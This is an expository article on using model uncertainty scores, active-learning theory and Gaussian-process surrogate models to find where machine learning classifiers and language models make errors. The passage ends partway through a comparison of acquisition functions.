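# Using model uncertainty to locate regions of poor behaviour in machine learning models

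## Uncertainty scores, decision boundaries and what counts as poor behaviour

A machine learning model that sorts inputs into categories usually returns a probability for each category along with its answer. The spread of those probabilities is the model's predictive uncertainty for an input. To find mistakes, a tester takes a trained model (the target model) and a large set of inputs without known answers, computes an uncertainty score for every input, and checks the highest-scoring ones first. If the model is wrong more often on inputs with higher scores, this finds more mistakes per check than picking inputs at random.

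Testers want such a shortcut because checking is slow and expensive. A person often has to supply the label, which is either the correct answer for an input or a verdict on the model's output. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a generative model can take seconds to produce one output, that reliable grading often requires paid raters or a second language model as judge, and that a full evaluation across several models and datasets can take days and cost thousands of dollars. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that specialised tasks require domain experts and that developers have to repeat the evaluation for each new release.

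Failures can also be rare. Suppose a model fails on one input in a thousand. A random sample of 200 inputs then has about an 82% chance of containing no failures. Huang and colleagues point out that testers run this risk when they shrink the test set to save resources. Whether an uncertainty score improves the odds of finding a failure depends on the score and on what the tester counts as a failure.

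### Confidence, margin, entropy and calibration

A classifier assigns a probability pᵢ to each class i, and the probabilities sum to one. The class with the largest probability is the model's answer. Three scores summarise how decided the model is:

- **Confidence** is the largest probability.
- **Margin** is the largest probability minus the second largest.
- **Predictive entropy** is H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log₂ of the number of classes, when the classes share it equally.

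Margin, confidence and entropy rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are more. For example, a model with five classes might give one input a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes and zero for the rest, and give another input 0.6 for one class and 0.1 for each of the other four. Margin and confidence rate the first input as more uncertain, but entropy rates the second as more uncertain (1.77 bits against 1 bit) because it counts the probability spread over the unlikely classes.

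The choice between these scores can be based on the loss used to judge predictions. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) define uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker would expect from acting as well as possible on the model's probabilities. If the loss is the squared error of a point prediction, this uncertainty is the variance. If it is the log loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true answer, the uncertainty is the entropy. If the loss counts only whether an answer is right or wrong, the uncertainty is one minus the confidence.

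All of this assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a system that reads eye scans for retinal disease. If the system is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans to which it gives an 80% probability of disease show disease. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that the result depends on the choice of bins. One fix that takes little computation is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw class scores by a single number fitted on held-out data before turning them into probabilities.

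Better calibration does not necessarily help a tester find a model's mistakes. Temperature scaling adjusts the model's confidence without changing its answers. With two classes, it also keeps inputs in the same order of confidence, so a tester who starts with the least confident input would check the same inputs in the same order. Even perfect calibration does not guarantee a useful order. A hypothetical model that reports 90% confidence on every input and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help a tester choose which inputs to check because it is the same for all of them.

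A more serious problem with raw class probabilities is that they cannot express "none of the above". Rudner and Toner describe a zip-code reader that has to spread its probability over the ten digits even when the image shows a squashed bug. They also stress that calibration achieved in the laboratory may not hold under distribution shift, a change between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. They give the example of an autonomous car trained in San Francisco and then driven in a Boston winter.

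### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A model can be unsure for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the input does not determine the answer. For example, a blurred digit may be a 1 or a 7, and no amount of study will show which. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model has learned too little about that kind of input, so more data or training could help.

Predictive entropy is high in both cases, so it does not distinguish them. This problem first became pressing in active learning, where the aim is to choose the inputs to label that will improve the model most per label. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) cites demonstrations in which a learner guided by plain entropy repeatedly chose points near the decision boundary (the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one answer to another) or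 in regions with noisy labels. Labelling more points in such regions may barely improve the model.

Their remedy was to look for disagreement. Suppose there are M versions of the model, all consistent with the training data. Write pₘ for the probabilities that version m assigns and p̄ for the average over all versions. The score is

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ),

the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members. Houlsby and colleagues named it BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. It is the mutual information between the unknown label and the model's parameters, that is, how much one expects to learn about the parameters by seeing the label. Computing that quantity directly would require updating the model for every candidate input and every possible label. Mutual information is symmetric, however, so one can work it out from the label's side, where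 the entropies involve only a handful of classes. The usual reading takes H(p̄) as total uncertainty, the average member entropy as the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part.

An invented example with three members and two classes shows how the scores behave. Entropies are in bits.

| Input | Members' probability for class 1 | Average | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
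|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.95, 0.5, 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 (true class is 2) | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

On input A, every member predicts a probability of 0.5. Because the members agree, the mutual information is zero and the formula counts the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric. The average prediction on input B is also 0.5, so the average alone cannot distinguish B from A. But on B, two of the members put nearly all the probability on opposite answers, with an entropy of 0.29 bits each. At least one of those two predictions must be badly off, and a label would show which.

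On input C, the members confidently agree on the wrong answer. C ranks lowest by entropy, and its mutual information is zero, the same as A's. Researchers call such mistakes confident errors, or unknown unknowns, and those who look for them use methods other than these scores. No formula applied to the members' outputs could detect the error, since the outputs on C would be identical if the answer were right.

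### How far to trust the split

Gillis and Trappenberg call the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the model class and on which features the model receives. For example, a blurred digit stops being ambiguous once the model also sees the rest of the address.

Mutual information can also miss disagreement between members. Gillis and Trappenberg, drawing on *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer and colleagues, 2022), warn that it stays low when members hold vague but different views. For example, if three members give a class probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, they disagree about which class is likelier, yet their mutual information is only about 0.02 bits. Researchers also disagree about what the measure should report when only two models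 remain plausible and each is certain of a different answer. A definition based on disagreement makes epistemic uncertainty as large as it can be in this case, while one that counts the plausible models makes it nearly zero. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) uses this example to show that researchers have no shared concept of epistemic uncertainty.

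Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that mutual information, the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, can contradict the standard definition, which is uncertainty that more data would reduce. The proof uses two kinds of input. All the training data comes from one kind, whose labels are fair coin flips. Every input of the other kind has the same label, a hidden bit (0 or 1) about which the training data contains no information. A prediction for an input of the unseen kind therefore carries one bit of uncertainty, and mutual information classes all of it as epistemic. More training data of the same sort will never reduce it, but a single label from the unseen kind removes it completely. "Reducible by more data" therefore means little until one specifies which data, although the definition still holds if data from anywhere counts. A tester who finds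 high epistemic uncertainty may need inputs from a different source, in which case relabelling more of the usual ones would waste money.

Bickford Smith and colleagues raise a different objection, that mutual information only estimates how far a model's uncertainty would fall with unlimited further data. In simple simulations where they could compute the true value, the estimate was often poor when there was little data. Even so, BALD, which uses mutual information as its score, beat predictive entropy at choosing training inputs in their comparison, perhaps because it estimates what the next label will teach about the parameters better than it estimates the long-run fall in uncertainty.

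### Where the members come from

The formula needs several versions of a model. One way to get them is to use a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights (Lakshminarayanan et al., 2016, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*). Ensembles commonly have five networks, which take five times the compute of one. The networks tend to agree on inputs like those in the training data and may diverge on unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement can indicate that an input is unfamiliar.

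Dropout sampling takes less computation than an ensemble. During training, dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's internal units at each step. With dropout left on after training, repeated passes of the same input through the network give slightly different predictions, which are used in place of predictions from separate ensemble members. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the passes are too similar to one another, so the method tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data.

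A Gaussian process estimates uncertainty with a single model instead of an ensemble. The model is a probability distribution over functions, built on a rule for how similar any two inputs are. Given the function's value at some inputs, it returns an expected value and a variance for every other input. The variance is small near the observed inputs and larger further away. Testers also use Gaussian processes as surrogate models, which predict where the target model will fail and take less computation to run.

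Ensembles have the best record of these methods in neural networks, and Gillis and Trappenberg treat them as the reference standard. But disagreement among an ensemble's members is not a direct measure of ignorance. Rudner and Toner note that all the members may give the same incorrect answer, as on input C, and that nobody can verify in advance that a given ensemble will avoid this. Young shows how training itself can make the members agree. In one experiment, eight small networks were trained on a problem with a true epistemic uncertainty of 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Their mutual information was 0.231 nats early in training but only 0.00035 by the end, because every network had converged on the same hedged prediction. The setting is artificial and assumes a training objective with a single best solution. Where many solutions fit the data equally well, Young finds that disagreement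 in linear models depends on the size of the random starting weights and can be far too high.

### Semantic entropy for language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability distribution for each token. Entropy can therefore be computed for each token, but it mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings that give the same answer. Liu and colleagues found that token entropy, averaged over the generated text, did no better than random selection for choosing which test inputs to label. They attribute this to paraphrase and to the overconfidence of current models, which keeps the scores within a narrow, low range.

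Semantic entropy moves the calculation from words to meanings. Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, set it out in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a second language model or a specialised entailment model decides.
3. Add up the probability of each group and compute SE = −Σⱼ qⱼ log₂ qⱼ, where qⱼ is the probability of group j.

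When the model's internal probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can serve as qⱼ. With five samples, the score ranges from 0 bits when all agree to 2.32 bits when all differ, as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) shows. A three-to-two split gives 0.97 bits.

Semantic entropy targets confabulations, which *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D (incorrect) on the next. Semantic entropy detects this variation. As with input C, it does not help when a model has absorbed a common misconception and repeats it every time,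 a limitation that Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

High scores can also mislead. In one of their examples, the samples gave the launch date of a television service as either "1998" or "1 October 1998", and the grouping step treated these as different meanings and flagged a harmless answer. Better grouping would fix that error, but not the cases in *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024), where a question has several acceptable answers with different meanings. As a hypothetical example, a model that suggests a different good restaurant each time has high semantic entropy but has made no mistake. Semantic entropy measures total uncertainty over meanings, so it has the same weakness as ordinary entropy on input A.

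### Two boundaries that are easy to confuse

People who test models near "the boundary" may mean either the decision boundary or the edge of a failure region. The decision boundary depends only on the model. With two classes, it lies where the predicted probability is 0.5, so anyone who can run the model can find it without labels. A failure region is a set of similar inputs on which the model's loss exceeds a stated threshold. Huang and colleagues write the set of failing inputs as {x : f(x) ≥ λ}, where f(x) scores how bad the model's output on x is and λ is the threshold. The region's edge lies where the loss crosses λ, and locating it requires labels or a good prediction of what they would be.

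A made-up classifier with a single number as input shows the difference. The true class changes from 1 to 2 at 5, but the model switches its prediction at 6, so it is wrong on everything between 5 and 6. One edge of this failure region is the decision boundary. A tester who samples around 6 will find mistakes just below it, but will also label inputs just above it, where the model is unsure but right. If the true class is also 1 between 8.5 and 9, for a subgroup missing from the training data, the model will confidently predict 2 there. Both edges of this second failure region are far from the decision boundary, so sampling around 6 will never reveal it.

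The two boundaries also correspond to different uncertainties. The target model's uncertainty is about the answer to an input, while a surrogate model's uncertainty is about whether the target fails on that input. The surrogate can be confident that the target fails on an input where the target is confident in its answer. The classifier's boundary mostly doesn't apply to systems that write free text, since they have no fixed list of answers to switch between. Testers can still define a failure region for these systems by scoring each output for the severity of its errors.

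### Three meanings of poor behaviour

In its simplest sense, poor behaviour is a wrong answer, an output that contradicts the input's label. Wrong answers are easy to count, but some are due to bad luck. If the labels of similar inputs split evenly between two classes, any model will be wrong on half of them.

Poor behaviour can mean a high error rate over a region of inputs, which requires a rule for which inputs count as similar. This is the meaning that matters to someone deciding whether to deploy a system or pass certain cases to a human, because errors harm the user whatever their cause. A hospital would want to know about a group of scans on which the model is wrong half the time, even if no doctor could do better.

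Excess error is the model's error on an input minus the lowest error any model could achieve there. It is the part of the error that a developer could hope to fix. On A, where the labels are evenly split, the error rate is 50% and the excess error is zero. On B, if the correct answer is clear and the averaged model breaks its tie at random, the error rate is also 50%, but all of it is excess. On C, if the correct answer is clear, the error rate and the excess error are both 100%.

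Each measure ranks the same three inputs differently. Predictive entropy ranks A and B equal first and C last, mutual information ranks B first, and excess error ranks C first, then B, then A.

Entropy is the expected log loss under the model's own probabilities, and Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees it will match the actual loss. For A, both are 1 bit, whichever class turns out to be correct. For C, the entropy is 0.14 bits but the actual loss is 5.64 bits.

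## When theory says uncertainty should point to errors

Suppose a model's probabilities are exactly right for each input, so a class given a probability of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being correct. The model predicts the most probable class, so its chance of error is one minus its confidence. Checking the least confident predictions first therefore means checking the most likely errors first, and no other order finds more errors on average for the same number of checks.

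This condition is stronger than calibration, which only constrains averages. A model can be calibrated without ranking its errors at all, like the earlier example with 90% confidence on every input.

However, a tester does not need exact probabilities. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines a classifier's conditional risk at an input as the expected loss of its answer there, and proves that a score only has to rank inputs by this risk. A model that overstates its confidence everywhere can therefore still rank inputs correctly, as long as the overstatement preserves their order. The result also covers classifiers that are far from optimal, because conditional risk depends on the answers they actually give.

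### Chow's reject rule

Researchers first used the ranking to decide when a machine should decline to answer. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with deriving the optimal rule in 1957. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for passing the input to a person. The average penalty for answering is one minus the confidence, so the machine should reject the input when that amount exceeds c. With two classes and c = 0.2, it answers class 1 if the probability of class 1 is above 0.8, answers class 2 if it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that only the range matters, not the exact probability, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action. Errors in the probabilities therefore don't change the decision unless they move an input across a threshold.

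A tester usually has a fixed number of checks instead of a penalty per rejection, but the solution has the same form. Franc and colleagues compare three versions of the problem: a fixed penalty for each rejection, a maximum error rate among accepted inputs, and a minimum share of inputs accepted. In all three, the best policy rejects inputs whose conditional risk is above a threshold, with a random choice where necessary for inputs exactly on it. A tester who can check 5% of inputs should therefore check the 5% with the highest conditional risk, which leaves the fewest expected errors among the rest.

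Suppose a model has a 45% chance of error on 5% of its inputs, a 20% chance on another 15%, and a 2% chance on the remaining 80%. The overall error rate is 6.85%. Checking the riskiest 5% of inputs would find about a third of the errors, whereas checking the same number at random would find about 5% of them.

That calculation needed no labels. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), shows more generally that one can compute the optimal system's error rate directly from how its rejection rate varies with the threshold. But if the model's probabilities are wrong, the computed error rate will be too.

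When labels are partly random, even a perfect ranking by risk cannot separate all the right answers from the wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real rankings with an ideal one that accepts every correct answer before any incorrect one. For a model that is right on 90% of inputs, the ideal ranking accepts 90% of them without a mistake. No score computed from the inputs can match this ideal ranking, because two identical inputs may have different labels.

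Rabanser and Papernot attribute the shortfall to five sources: noisy labels, a model too simple for the task, inputs ranked in the wrong order, small samples, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and shifted data. Recalibration does little to correct the ranking. Temperature scaling can change the ranking when there are more than two classes, but in their experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it improved calibration and left the shortfall about the same. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most.

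They also describe training a second model to predict where the first is wrong, to check whether the first model's confidence ranks its errors well. If the second model identifies mistakes better than that confidence does, the confidence has ranked some inputs in the wrong order. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the ranking is good, because the second model may have missed a pattern.

### Many errors, little excess error

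Ranking inputs by their chance of error does not rank them by excess error, which is the error above the lowest achievable at that input. With two classes, write η(x) for the true probability of class 1 at input x. Predicting class 1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and predicting class 2 is wrong with probability η(x). A classifier that predicts the less likely class therefore has an excess error of |2η(x) − 1|, the difference between the two. A classifier that predicts the more likely class has no excess error, even if it is often wrong.

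| η(x) | Error of the better answer | Error of the worse answer | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 0.55 | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| 0.75 | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| 0.95 | 5% | 95% | 90 points |

At η = 0.55, a classifier that predicts the less likely class makes 55 mistakes per 100 inputs, but the best possible classifier would still make 45. If a tester sent those 55 mistakes to the developers, most would reflect randomness in the labels, and correcting the classifier would reduce the total by only 10. At η = 0.95, the wrong choice produces 95 mistakes and the right one 5, so nearly all of the mistakes are worth fixing.

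Castro and Nowak (2007), in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, write the total excess error of a classifier as

∫ |2η(x) − 1| dP(x),

where the integral covers only the inputs on which the classifier and the best possible classifier disagree, and P(x) describes how common each input is. The best classifier switches answers where η(x) crosses 0.5, which is the true boundary. All the excess error therefore lies between the estimated boundary and the true one. It costs least per input right beside the true boundary and most where the true answer is clear.

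Points "between" the estimated and true boundaries can be far from the estimated boundary. The made-up classifier switches its answer at 6, but the true class changes at 5, so it has excess error from 5 to 6. It also has excess error in the missing subgroup from 8.5 to 9, because the edges of that subgroup are part of the true boundary too.

When the model's probabilities equal the true ones, the two boundaries coincide and excess error is zero everywhere. Uncertainty then ranks the errors perfectly, but a developer could not fix any of them without giving the model more information.

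Uncertainty can point to excess error only if the model is somewhat wrong. Suppose its probability for class 1 is always within 0.1 of η. It can then be on the wrong side of 0.5 only where its own probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, so a tester who checks that band will cover every input with excess error. But η is also within 0.1 of 0.5 on those inputs, so the assumption that justifies looking near the estimated boundary also limits the excess there to 20 percentage points. For an excess of 90 points, the model must give class 1 a probability below 0.5 when η is 0.95, or above 0.5 when η is 0.05, so it must be off by at least 0.45. A model this wrong need not give a probability near 0.5.

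### Locating a boundary by halving

Labels near a boundary can also be used to train a better classifier with fewer labels. In the simplest case, inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the class switches once, at an unknown threshold, with no noise. The learner labels the midpoint. If the midpoint belongs to the left-hand class, the threshold is further right and nothing in the left half needs a label. The learner then labels the midpoint of the remaining half, and so on.

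Ten labels chosen by binary search shrink the remaining interval to 1/1,024 of the line, a precision of about 0.001. Random labels fall near the threshold only by chance, so reaching the same precision takes about 1,000 of them. The advantage grows with the precision required, and Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives a case where 20 labels achieve what would otherwise take a million. Uncertainty sampling produces the same binary search if the model is least sure in the middle of the remaining interval.

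The reduction in labels depends on the class switching only once. Without that assumption, the learner finds out nothing about the rest of the left half from a label at 0.5. Dasgupta examined this problem in an earlier paper, *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005). Suppose one class occupies a single short interval, which is equally likely to be any of 1,000 slices of the line. Each label rules out only one slice, so any method has to try about half of them for an even chance of finding the interval. Once the learner has found a point inside it, halving locates both edges quickly.

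A failure region can be an interval of this kind. In theory, a tester then has no shortcut for finding it without some prior clue to its position, but does have one for tracing its edges. Surrogate models have their own guarantees for that second task.

Querying near the boundary can prevent a learner from finding its mistakes. In an example from Dasgupta's survey, the data form four groups along a line, and the two outer groups hold 90% of the data. A small initial random sample may come entirely from the outer groups. The first estimated boundary then falls in one of the inner groups, and every later query falls in that group too. The learner never queries the other inner group, where its predictions are confident and wrong. Its error rate settles at 5% even with unlimited labels, although another boundary would achieve 2.5%.

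The remedy is to keep every candidate classifier that the labels have not ruled out, and to query inputs on which any of them disagree. In the example, the candidates include all thresholds between the two outer groups, so they disagree about the neglected group and the learner will request labels for it. This is safer than using an ensemble of five networks, which may all assign the neglected group to the same class.

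### How noise and smoothness change the saving

Plain halving fails with noisy labels because a single wrong label sends the search permanently into the wrong half. Castro and Nowak describe a version that can recover, in which the learner keeps a probability for every possible position of the threshold, queries the median position, and updates the probabilities after each label. Suppose each label matches the better answer at least 90% of the time, and the first label, at 0.5, indicates that the threshold is to the left. The left half's probability rises from 50% to 90%, and the next query moves to the new median, at about 0.28. If the first label was wrong, later labels can shift the probability back. They also give a bound on excess error for a related algorithm, under which about 90 labels are enough to reach an excess of 0.001. That is nine times as many as without noise, but the error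 still falls exponentially with the number of labels.

That result requires η to jump at the threshold, from at most 0.1 on one side to at least 0.9 on the other. If η passes through 0.5 gradually, labels near the threshold are close to coin flips. The noise parameter κ describes how gradual the change is. Near the threshold, |η(x) − 0.5| is proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to the power κ − 1. At κ = 1, η jumps; at κ = 2, it crosses 0.5 in roughly a straight line; and at higher values, it is flatter near the threshold. Castro and Nowak consider κ = 2 the most likely case in practice because errors in measuring the inputs smooth out any jump.

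For the hardest problems of this kind with κ = 2, excess error falls at best in proportion to 1/n with n chosen labels and to n^(−2/3) with n random ones. Ignoring constant factors, reaching an excess error of 0.001 takes about 1,000 chosen labels or 32,000 random ones.

With more than one input dimension, the boundary is a curve or surface instead of a point. Castro and Nowak search along a grid of parallel lines across the input space to find where each line crosses the boundary, then interpolate between the crossings. Within a distance r of any point, the boundary departs from a simple polynomial by at most a constant times r^α, where α is a smoothness parameter, so fewer lines are needed when α is higher.

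For d dimensions, let ρ = (d − 1)/α. The best worst-case rates are n^(−κ/(2κ+ρ−2)) with chosen labels and n^(−κ/(2κ+ρ−1)) with random ones. To reach an excess error ε, random labelling therefore needs (1/ε)^(1/κ) times as many labels, again ignoring constants. For ε = 0.001, this factor is 32 at κ = 2, 10 at κ = 3 and 2 at κ = 10. The factor falls because a larger κ means η is flatter around the boundary, and when η is nearly flat, labels there give almost no information about where the boundary is.

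Dimension and smoothness cancel out of that ratio, but they still determine the total number of labels. With κ = 2 and α = 2, reaching an excess error of 0.01 takes about 1,000 chosen labels in three dimensions and about 10 million in eleven. A tenfold saving is little help if it still leaves 10 million labels to collect. Images have thousands of dimensions, so only training experiments, not these formulas, can establish whether deep networks will show a useful saving.

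The original method also needs α and κ in advance to choose its grid spacing, but nobody knows them in practice. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (Locatelli, Carpentier and Kpotufe, 2017) removes this requirement. Its procedure starts with a coarse grid and keeps halving the spacing until the labels run out, which adapts it to the noise. On each line, it repeatedly labels three points, at the quarter, half and three-quarter marks of the remaining interval. If the midpoint is too close to the boundary for its label to be clear, the outer two can still show that the boundary lies between them.

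When the smoothness α is unknown, the procedure runs repeatedly with increasing guesses for α. Each run classifies only inputs safely away from its estimated boundary, and later runs never change those classifications, so a guess that is too high can cause errors only in the narrow strip still undecided. The result matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

Locatelli and colleagues also observe that noise has two opposite effects. A sharp jump in η makes the boundary easy to locate, but each input on the wrong side then adds more error. A gradual change makes the boundary harder to locate, but misplacing it adds little error, just as the wrong choice at η = 0.55 raises the chance of error by only 10 percentage points. A tester who uses many labels to locate such a boundary precisely may therefore gain very little accuracy.

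All these searches assume that the learner can get a label at or very near any point it chooses. That is reasonable with a large enough pool of real inputs. But if a program has to generate the inputs itself, they may not have meaningful labels. In character recognition, for example, a person may be unable to label a generated shape that falls between two letters (Hino, 2020, *Active Learning*).

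### Where the guarantees end

#### The wrong model class

The largest savings require that at least one candidate classifier fits the data perfectly. If none does, the number of labels needed depends on ν, the error rate of the best candidate, and ε, the extra error that the learner will accept. Dasgupta reports that this number must grow with ν²/ε² under any query rule, compared with ν/ε² for random labelling. For small ε, the saving is therefore a factor of about 1/ν, which does not grow as ε shrinks. If the best candidate is wrong on 10% of inputs, choosing well which inputs to label can cut the number of labels about tenfold.

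Those labels also lead only to the best candidate, which may be poor. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) notes that a learner restricted to a fixed, limited set of classifiers may never reach the lowest possible error rate. In the made-up example, a learner restricted to single thresholds could move its boundary from 6 to 5, but every threshold near 5 misclassifies the subgroup between 8.5 and 9. Because all the good candidates make the same mistake there, comparing their predictions cannot reveal it.

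The same gap appears when a model predicts numbers. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996), in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, divide expected squared error into three parts. Noise is variation in the answer itself, which no learner or training set changes. Variance is how much the prediction would differ from one training set to another. Squared bias is the error that remains after averaging predictions over training sets. Their method picks the inputs expected to reduce variance most, and they state that it assumes bias is negligible. A tester looking for a model's systematic mistakes can't assume this, because bias is what the tester wants to find.

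Rabanser and Papernot found that simpler models fell further short of the ideal ranking. They compared models from logistic regression to a small neural network on artificial data, and three image networks of increasing size on photographs. They acknowledge that extra capacity often both reduces errors and improves the ranking, so part of the benefit of a larger model may come from better ranking.

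#### Shifted data

Distribution shift can undermine the ranking in two ways. If only the mix of inputs changes, η(x) stays the same, but inputs that were rare in training become common, and the model may have learned little about them. If the relation between inputs and answers changes, η changes too, and probabilities that were exact become wrong even on familiar inputs. The model's outputs on those inputs stay the same, so its uncertainty does not reflect the change.

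Rabanser and Papernot tested shifts of increasing severity by distorting artificial data and corrupting photographs. They also used a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital. As the shift grew, the rankings fell further below the ideal, and the models made more errors on the inputs they were most confident about.

#### Information missing from the input

η(x) depends on what x includes. Suppose a group of patients have identical records, and the correct answer is class 1 for 90% of them. The other 10% have a genetic variant that the records omit, and their correct answer is class 2. A model that gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 meets every standard used so far, because it has no excess error and its confidence matches its chance of being correct. Yet it is wrong for every patient with the variant.

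No score computed from the records can rank those patients above the others, because their records are identical. If a clinic adds a test for the variant, η becomes 1 for most patients and 0 for the rest, and the old model's excess error on the second group becomes 100 percentage points. Testers need this extra information before they can find these errors, and the model's 10% uncertainty doesn't indicate which information is missing.

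## Estimating the edge of a failure region with a surrogate model

Mapping a failure region also means searching for a boundary, but the unknown is the target model's loss f(x) instead of the true class. The tester wants to find every input where f(x) is at least the failure threshold λ. Measuring f(x) requires running the target model on x and grading its output. The tester can do this for only a few hundred of the many thousands of possible inputs, so they have to infer most of the region.

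The tester therefore fits a surrogate model to the evaluations made so far. For any other input, the surrogate gives a predicted loss and a standard deviation for that prediction. The tester uses an acquisition function, a score computed from these two numbers, to choose which input to evaluate next. The tester then refits the surrogate with the new result and repeats the cycle.

This procedure uses the surrogate's uncertainty, not the target model's. The made-up classifier from the earlier sections makes wrong predictions with high confidence between 8.5 and 9, but a surrogate with no evaluations nearby can still have high uncertainty about whether the classifier fails at 8.75. *Active Testing* (2021), which uses surrogates to choose test inputs, recommends surrogates whose predictions differ from the target model's. A surrogate that repeated the target's predictions would also repeat its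 high-confidence errors.

### The Gaussian-process posterior

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. Before any evaluations, it needs an expected loss m and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the losses at two inputs. After some evaluations with results y, the prediction for a new input x has mean and variance

μ(x) = m + kₓᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ kₓ.

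Here kₓ lists the kernel values between x and each evaluated input, K holds the kernel values among the evaluated inputs, I is the identity matrix, and s² is the noise variance of one evaluation. The mean is m plus a weighted sum of the differences between the observed and expected losses. The variance is its prior value minus the variance explained by the evaluations.

For example, suppose m is 0, the prior variance is 1, and a single noiseless evaluation returns a loss of 1. An input whose loss has a correlation of 0.8 with the evaluated loss gets μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.6. At a correlation of 0.2, μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.98, close to its prior value of 1.

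With a fixed kernel, σ depends on which inputs the tester has evaluated but not on the results y, which appear only in the formula for μ. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) point out in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* that always evaluating the input with the largest σ ignores the observations.

The kernel encodes an assumption about how quickly the loss can change between similar inputs. A common choice, the squared exponential, sets the covariance to exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length scale. Suppose a tester has evaluated the made-up classifier at 8 and 9.5 and found zero loss at both. With m = 0, the predicted loss at 8.75 is zero for any length scale, but σ there is 0.10 if ℓ = 2 and 1.0 if ℓ = 0.3. For λ = 0.5, the estimated chance of a failure at 8.75 is less than one in a million with ℓ = 2 and 31% with ℓ = 0.3. The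 classifier does fail there, but a tester would have a reason to check only with the shorter length scale.

### Choosing the next evaluation

The best acquisition function depends on whether the tester wants the worst failure, the edge of the region or a varied collection of failures. An invented example with λ = 0.5 shows how the choices differ. It has three candidates, unrelated to the inputs in the earlier table:

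- A, with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.05
- B, with μ = 0.7 and σ = 0.25
- D, with μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1

Under the surrogate, their chances of being failures are 50%, 79% and 99.997%.

| Acquisition function | A | B | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound (β = 1) | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.00 | D |
| Entropy of fail or pass, in bits | 1 | 0.75 | 0.0005 | A |
| Straddle | 0.10 | 0.29 | −0.20 | B |
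| Restricted variance (β = 0) | 0.0025 | 0.0625 | 0.01 | B |

The **upper confidence bound**, μ + βσ, is a score for finding the largest loss. Srinivas and colleagues describe it as a compromise between two simpler rules. Choosing the largest μ tends to get stuck at a local peak, while choosing the largest σ wastes evaluations on inputs that are unlikely to be the maximum. With β = 1, the score selects D, the probable worst failure. Above a β of about 1.33, it selects B because B's larger σ then outweighs D's larger μ. Evaluating D would do little to locate the edge, since the surrogate already places D well inside the failure region.

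Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, designed the **straddle** score, 1.96σ − |μ − λ|, to find the edge of a region. It is high for inputs whose predicted loss is uncertain and close to the threshold. A negative score means that the threshold lies outside the surrogate's 95% interval for the loss, as it does for D. B scores highest because its loss could plausibly be far above or far below 0.5.

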